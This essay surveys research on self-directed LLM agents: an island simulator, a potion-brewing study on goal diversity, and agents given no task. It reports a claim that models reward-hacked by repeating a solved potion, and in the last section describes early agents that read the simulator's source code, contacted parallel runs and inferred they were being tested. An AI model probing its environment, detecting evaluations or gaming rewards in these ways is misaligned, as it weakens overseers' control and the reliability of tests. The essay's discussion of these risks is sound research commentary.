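The network's weights were the same in the first hour and the last, so none of this is learning in the sense used for the robot arm or CURIOUS. What changed was the text that the network received. If m stands for the agent's notes, its policy is

π(a|o,g,m).

The network writes the goal g itself. When agent 9 writes that it wants to spell its name, the sentence becomes part of the conversation and influences its later actions, just as a user's instruction would. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025) describes a similar agent that sets its own task in a separate step of its loop. Eko's loop has no such step, so a goal appears only if the model happens to write one.

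The whole agent, including its files, has learned if new notes lead to better actions for the same observation and goal. For example, with twelve cubes in view and the goal of building many towers, an agent builds two towers if it lacks the note about the rock, but throws the rock first if it has the note. This kind of learning is easy to inspect and undo because deleting a passage deletes the skill. Nobody could find the robot arm's cube-pushing skill in its weights and remove it as cleanly.

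*Look Before You Leap* (2026) turns the same idea into a deliberate method. Its agent explores for a fixed number of steps without a task, then uses what happened to write a summary of how the environment works. The stated purpose of this exploration is to gather information, whereas Eko's instructions asked it to record what it learned but not to prepare for anything.

### Six potions, 175 people and five models

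Agents that can choose their goals may keep choosing the same one. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models with 175 people in a game with six potions to brew. Each potion requires two or four of four available ingredients, added in the right order, so it has 12 or 24 possible recipes. After 12 practice rounds with assigned potions, the player plays 144 rounds, in each of which they choose a potion, try a recipe and find out whether it worked.

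Players then took a surprise test in which they had to brew every potion without feedback. People received no extra pay or course credit for learning the recipes, so any effort to learn them all was largely their own choice. Each model played 50 games in text form, with a record of all its earlier rounds.

The researchers measured variety by the entropy of the choices,

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of rounds in which the player chose potion i. Entropy is 0 for a player who always chooses the same potion and ln 6, or about 1.79, for one who chooses all six equally often.

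| Player | Success in free rounds | Success in the test | Chose the same potion as in the last round | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% | 1.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% | 1.51 |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 35% | 1.41 |

People typically worked out one recipe after another and then rehearsed them in turn. GPT-5 and Qwen3 usually found one recipe and brewed it again and again. GPT-5's median test score was 17%, the score of a player who knows one of the six recipes and fails at the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also stayed with one potion, nearly always the first on the list, but usually never found its recipe. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments to behave like people, changed potions often but learned little.

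Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception. It learned almost every recipe and repeated potions about as often as people did, although its 50 games varied less than games played by different people.

Molinaro and colleagues interpret the repetition by GPT-5 and Qwen3 as reward hacking, meaning the models exploited a known solution to collect positive feedback. That interpretation assumes the point of the game was to learn. The prompt described a game in which "you create potions" and contained no instruction to master all six, so brewing the same potion 144 times is a successful way to play it.

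The repetition was hard to remove. When GPT-5 reasoned step by step, it succeeded in 99% of free rounds and repeated its last choice 98% of the time. When told to act as a university student in a study, it still repeated its choice 95% of the time. Reasoning did make Qwen3's choices more varied. A newer model, GPT-5.4, played through the same web page as the human participants and still repeated its choice 84% of the time, often without success.

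### Agents with only notes, and agents with office files

An earlier study found that models differ in what they do when given no task. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) gave six models a memory and a way to message a human operator, and told them they had no task and could do what they wanted. Each model had three runs of ten cycles, and ended each cycle by writing a note to itself for the next.

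In seven of the 18 runs the agent set itself a project. One run of OpenAI's o3 designed an algorithm inspired by ants, wrote a program to test it and looked for bugs, although it had no way to run the program. In four runs the agent experimented on itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, predicted that its next cycle would begin with a message to the operator, but it read its own notes first. In the other seven runs the agent wrote philosophy about its own nature. GPT-5 and o3 set themselves projects in every run, and Claude Opus 4.1 wrote philosophy in all three of its runs, though three runs are too few to show that a model always behaves this way.

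Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, found far less activity. They placed ten mostly small or older models in folders of records from a fictional public service, such as a hospital planning its staffing, with prompts like "Do what you want." The records contained problems to solve, such as gaps in the data. The agents looked at the records in 97% of runs but produced a document or a task of their own in only 19%. In 80% they wrote no file and kept going, mostly rereading, until they reached the 50-turn limit or ran out of time. When asked for a summary, the agents produced something in 86% of runs.

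### Why the results differ

The island runs with GPT-5.5 and Kimi suggest that differences between models explain part of this. Kozachek and Srivastava also tried the prompt "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." Given this prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on one of the problems in 87% of its runs, compared with 3% for nine other models. In 35% of its runs, it also wrote a file that contradicted the records.

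But several models took part in more than one study, and their behaviour changed with the setting:

| Model | In one setting | In another |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | island: showed all four signs of play | potions: kept choosing the first one listed |
| GPT-5 | notes only: carried out a project in every run | potions: repeated one it had solved |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | notes only: examined itself in every run | potions: practised all six |
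| Claude Sonnet 4 | notes only: examined itself in every run | office files: produced something in 32% of runs |

The environments encourage different habits. The potion game offers six fixed choices and confirms success immediately, so a solved potion is always a safe choice. On the island nothing confirms that a drawing is a success, and every hour the drawing disappears while the note about it remains. An agent that reads in its notes that it has already made an anchor has a reason to make something else. The office files are part of someone else's work, which may discourage agents from changing them. In 32% of the open-ended runs the agents said they needed an instruction, compared with 1% in an earlier experiment with an almost empty workspace. Only 0.8% of the open-ended runs included a statement that the files should stay as they were.

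Memory and running time also differ. The island agents ran for 30 hours and started fresh each hour. The potion players had a growing list of past rounds, which might lead a language model to continue the pattern it sees. But shortening that list to as few as 12 rounds hardly changed which potions the models chose. No study has varied the environment, the memory and the instructions separately with the same model, so their relative importance remains unknown.

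### The agent's own goals, or echoes

Agent 9 came up with the goal of spelling its name in cubes, but the researchers had told it that its name was Eko. Many of the island goals similarly came partly from the agents and partly from what the researchers had given them.

These goals are the agent's own in that it selects and pursues them, judges the result, and revises or drops them without anyone else's involvement. They also depend on its history. Agent 9 built a memorial because it had lost its ring, and agent 12 chose new pictures based on what it had already drawn. Eko counts as autotelic by the looser standard of Colas and colleagues, although it receives no reward for its own learning.

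The agents' activities may equally reflect how people write about free time. People often write about bowling, constellations and monuments, and a model told that it is curious and easily bored can be expected to write something that fits that description. The cognitive scientist Eunice Yiu told MIT Technology Review that the agents could just be "trying to abide by the prompt, trying to imitate humans" (quoted in Slashdot, *Left Alone With Nothing To Do, AI Agents Started Playing*, 2026). Phillip Isola, who co-wrote the study, calls the system "an artifact that learned from our culture". Szeider also considers training on human text the most plausible explanation for what his agents did.

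The evidence against the prompt as the main source of the agents' goals is stronger than the evidence against training. If the curious persona had produced the goals, removing it should have narrowed the Opus 4.7 agents' range of activities, and adding it should have widened the range for GPT-5.5 and Kimi. Neither happened. A persona also made little difference to GPT-5's choice of potions. The message telling agents to continue doing whatever they wanted is harder to rule out as a source, because every island agent received it.

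Cloos and colleagues argue that the agents can't simply have been replaying memorised examples, since they learned things about a world that did not exist when the model was trained. This is convincing for the techniques but less so for the goals. Agent 1 could not have learned from any text how this simulator treats a throw during a jump, but trying to set a height record is a familiar human aim. The differences between agents don't settle the question either, because a language model's output is partly random and its notes can preserve a small early difference for the rest of the run. Finding out whether such goals depend on human examples would require a model trained on text without games or monuments, which none of these studies had.

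Training on human text doesn't guarantee human-like choices, as the potion game shows. A goal can also be one's own without being original. A child who lines up bottles in the hall after seeing bowling on television has a goal of her own, although she did not invent the game. Whether the agent wants anything is a harder question, which behaviour alone can't answer. The agents' statements are little help, because models disagree so much about them. When Szeider had six models continue the same 18 histories and rate the experience behind them on a scale from 1 to 10, ratings of a single history could range from 1 to 9.

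### When self-direction meets instructions

Cloos and colleagues warn that an agent's self-direction can conflict with following instructions and weaken people's control over it. Their early runs, before they isolated the agents, illustrate the problem. Some agents read the island's source code, and others came across parallel runs and began to interact with them. Some inferred from the names and layout of nearby folders that they were in an experiment, and started taking notes on what it was testing.

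The researchers therefore recommend free play only in closed environments that record everything, and strict obedience elsewhere, because a car on a public road, for example, should not improvise. They also warn that training models for play alone could upset the balance between play and obedience. After choosing their own goals for 30 hours, the island agents took up the tasks the researchers assigned. But each task came at the start of a new session, when the agent had no unfinished goal of its own to give up.
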